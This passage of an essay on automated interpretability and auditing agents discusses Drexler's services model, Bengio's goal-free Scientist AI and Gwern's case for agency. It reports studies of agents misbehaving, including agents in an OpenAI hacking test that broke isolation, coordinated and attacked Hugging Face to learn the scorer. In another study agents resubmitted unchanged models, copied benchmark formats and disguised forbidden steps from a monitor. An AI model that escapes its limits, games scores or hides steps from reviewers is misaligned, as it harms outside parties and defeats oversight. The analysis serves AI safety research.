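Drexler argues only against agents that keep transforming themselves in pursuit of open-ended goals, because a collection of services could do the same work with less risk. He counts stable, task-oriented agents among the things that services can produce, and HYVE would qualify as one.

Someone still has to decide which services to combine and what to use them for. Drexler expected that defining new search spaces would depend on human insight for some time. Circuit research is an example, since ACDC can search a graph of the model only after someone has chosen how to divide the model into parts. Drexler also concedes that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services.

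### A scientist that is not an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose removing agency from the research system itself. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference.

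Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals, and its only output would be probabilities. It has two parts. A world model proposes theories $T$ to explain the data $D$ and weighs them by

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(T)\,P(D \mid T)$$

so a theory gains weight if it is plausible beforehand, which favours simple theories, and if it predicts the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. In simplified form, the probability of answer $Y$ to question $X$ is

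$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The sum is usually far too long to calculate, so a neural network would approximate it. Because each question has only one correct probability, a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

Bengio and colleagues claim that such a system could also design experiments. One standard way to get from probabilities to experiments is to choose the experiment $e$ that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most:

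$$\text{gain}(e) = H(T) - \sum_r P(r \mid e)\,H(T \mid e, r)$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty about the theories in bits, and $r$ runs over the possible results. Suppose head 1 in layer 16 of Llama's addition circuit is equally likely to be a backup or to have no role, which is one bit of uncertainty. Both theories predict no drop in accuracy if researchers switch off this head alone, so that experiment provides no information. If they switch it off together with the two other heads that carry C, only the backup theory predicts a further drop, so the experiment provides the full bit. A program can choose the second experiment on this basis without favoring either result.

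But the program can do this only if the backup theory is already on the list, and Claude thought of it only after its first prediction had failed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can never be sure it hasn't missed a theory, and they compare the search to finding mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest including all existing human theories, but this helps less with a newly trained model whose circuits nobody has studied.

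They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. An interpretability system that repeatedly requested the most informative experiment and ran it would have much the same structure. In practice, this adaptive loop might look a lot like a bounded agent. The remaining difference is that it would choose experiments for their information rather than for a score, so it would have no reason to reword a label 45 times, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did.

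Scientist AI is a research plan, so there are no results to compare with those of existing agents. As a short-term step, Bengio and colleagues propose fine-tuning an existing model to act as a guardrail. It would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. An auditing agent could work under such a guardrail.

### Choosing one's own computations

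The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete systems without agency, partly because people slow the work down. When a person takes longer to check experiments than an agent takes to run them, a faster agent saves little time, so anyone who wants faster results has a reason to cut the checking.

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. Some data are more useful than others, and some problems need more computation. A system that can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next should therefore learn more from the same resources. For example, researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop it after a fraction of the sample a fixed design would need.

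Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best system that can only answer, because an agent can always choose to take no action except answering. This assumes the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. AuditBench's investigator had not learned this, since it did worse when it could also steer the target towards honesty, even though it could ignore that option.

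One of Gwern's examples suggests that a little choice may be enough. Customers who look at two random queues and join the shorter one avoid most of the very long waits they would face if they picked a queue at random. Looking at three or more queues adds much less. Similarly, in the idealised searches for backup heads, most of the saving came from adding a second round of experiments.

Gwern and Drexler disagree less about interpretability than their conclusions suggest. Gwern's argument supports letting a system choose its data, computations and experiments, and a bounded agent can do all of that. His argument gives no direct reason to let the agent choose what to investigate. But he expects competition to keep pushing people to give agents more freedom, and if he is right, limits that work well now may not last.

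### Whether a bounded task keeps an agent bounded

Drexler argues that a system with a bounded task need not try to acquire resources, but such a system still might. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI gave agents separate tasks in a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks.

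The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also say their data was missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. These limits affect the details more than the main finding that agents with bounded tasks left their test environment.

The agents mostly still aimed for a passing score but used means nobody had given them. Some went further and risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. A narrow question was not enough to keep them bounded because the limits on their tools and contacts failed.

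An audit sandbox can have some of the same weaknesses. Auditors often run many copies of an agent at once and score the answers automatically, and some tasks, such as finding a planted behaviour in a harmless model, may have no solution. An agent that runs its own code may also need to install software, and OpenAI's agents communicated through the system that supplied their software packages. Auditors can reduce the pressure to cheat by accepting "I found nothing" as an answer. AuditBench instead requires ten guesses.

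In OpenAI's test, agents were told to break into software, so they were already looking for weaknesses, whereas an auditor's task is to question or inspect a model. Many interpretability agents also have much less access than the agents in that test. SAGE, for instance, can only submit texts and read activations, so it has few ways to reach another computer. But an auditor also reads text from a target model that may be trying to mislead it, and the target could influence the agent that way.

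### Agents with more of the research to decide

Two studies from 2026 gave agents more responsibility than most interpretability systems do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to repair known faults in language models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that human researchers had just spent months on. In both, people still set the limits:

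| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How to reduce one named failure in a small model | The central question of an unpublished paper |
| What the agent chooses | Training method and data | Hypotheses, data, experiments and conclusions |
| Limits | 48 hours; about 30 minutes of training per method | Six days; $3,000 for language-model calls, plus computing for experiments |
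| Feedback during the run | A score for each method | Reviews written by language models |
| Final judge | A benchmark the agents never saw, and audits with Petri | The paper's original authors |

Chen and colleagues studied ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel and could read one another's results. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training the target. Another copy of Claude then checked that the code matched the description and used no benchmark data or answers from stronger models.

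A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{new score}_b - \text{original score}_b}{1 - \text{original score}_b}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore scores 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This discourages methods that fix one symptom and leave the others. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

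The top method beat the untreated model on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to larger models and almost all of the Petri audits. On the seven failures for which human researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the 28 researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results also don't show whether learning from earlier attempts helped the agents, because no agent had to submit 150 methods in advance.

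The agents used only part of the freedom they had. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% belonged to one family of training methods. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with an idea and 30 without.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks' format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step to hide it from the reviewer. None of these attempts produced a winning method. However, the monitor was also built on Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

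In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the agent was optimising the Petri score. An audit is weaker evidence once an agent has trained a model to pass it, because the model may have improved mainly on what the audit measures.

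These successes depend on having a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when research is hard for people to supervise, agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. Much of interpretability is closer to this situation than to Chen and colleagues' experiments, since a label or circuit description can score well and still be wrong.

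Kirgis and colleagues tested agents, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, on two research questions that had no reliable score. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model for tables was built to handle. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

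The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but gave them up after small or badly chosen tests. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began to argue that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, which one of the authors called "a huge leap".

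More freedom would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their budget for language-model calls unspent. Reviews by language models also identified many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Anthropic's investigator became fixated in a similar way, though it too had the tools to change direction.

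The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw much the same failures, although that agent ran out of money instead of leaving it unspent. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results.

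The agents in this study had full access to the web and a computer of their own, but the researchers found no significant attempts to cheat. Such access therefore doesn't always lead to behaviour like that in the OpenAI incident. The models, tasks and scoring all differed between the two cases, so it isn't clear which of them explains the different behaviour.

Bad ideas did little harm to Chen and colleagues' agents, because each one took about half an hour of training and received a low score. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or the test was weak. An interpretability agent that tries to raise a label's detection score has an easier task, like that of Chen and colleagues' agents. Deciding what an explanation should cover is harder, because the agent has to rely on its own judgment, as Kirgis and colleagues'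 agents did.

Auditing is also difficult because the failures auditors look for may not have a test yet. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for repair agents to use. An auditing agent could supply the transcripts. If a person decided which failures to pass on, the auditing agent would not be choosing the repair agents' aims.
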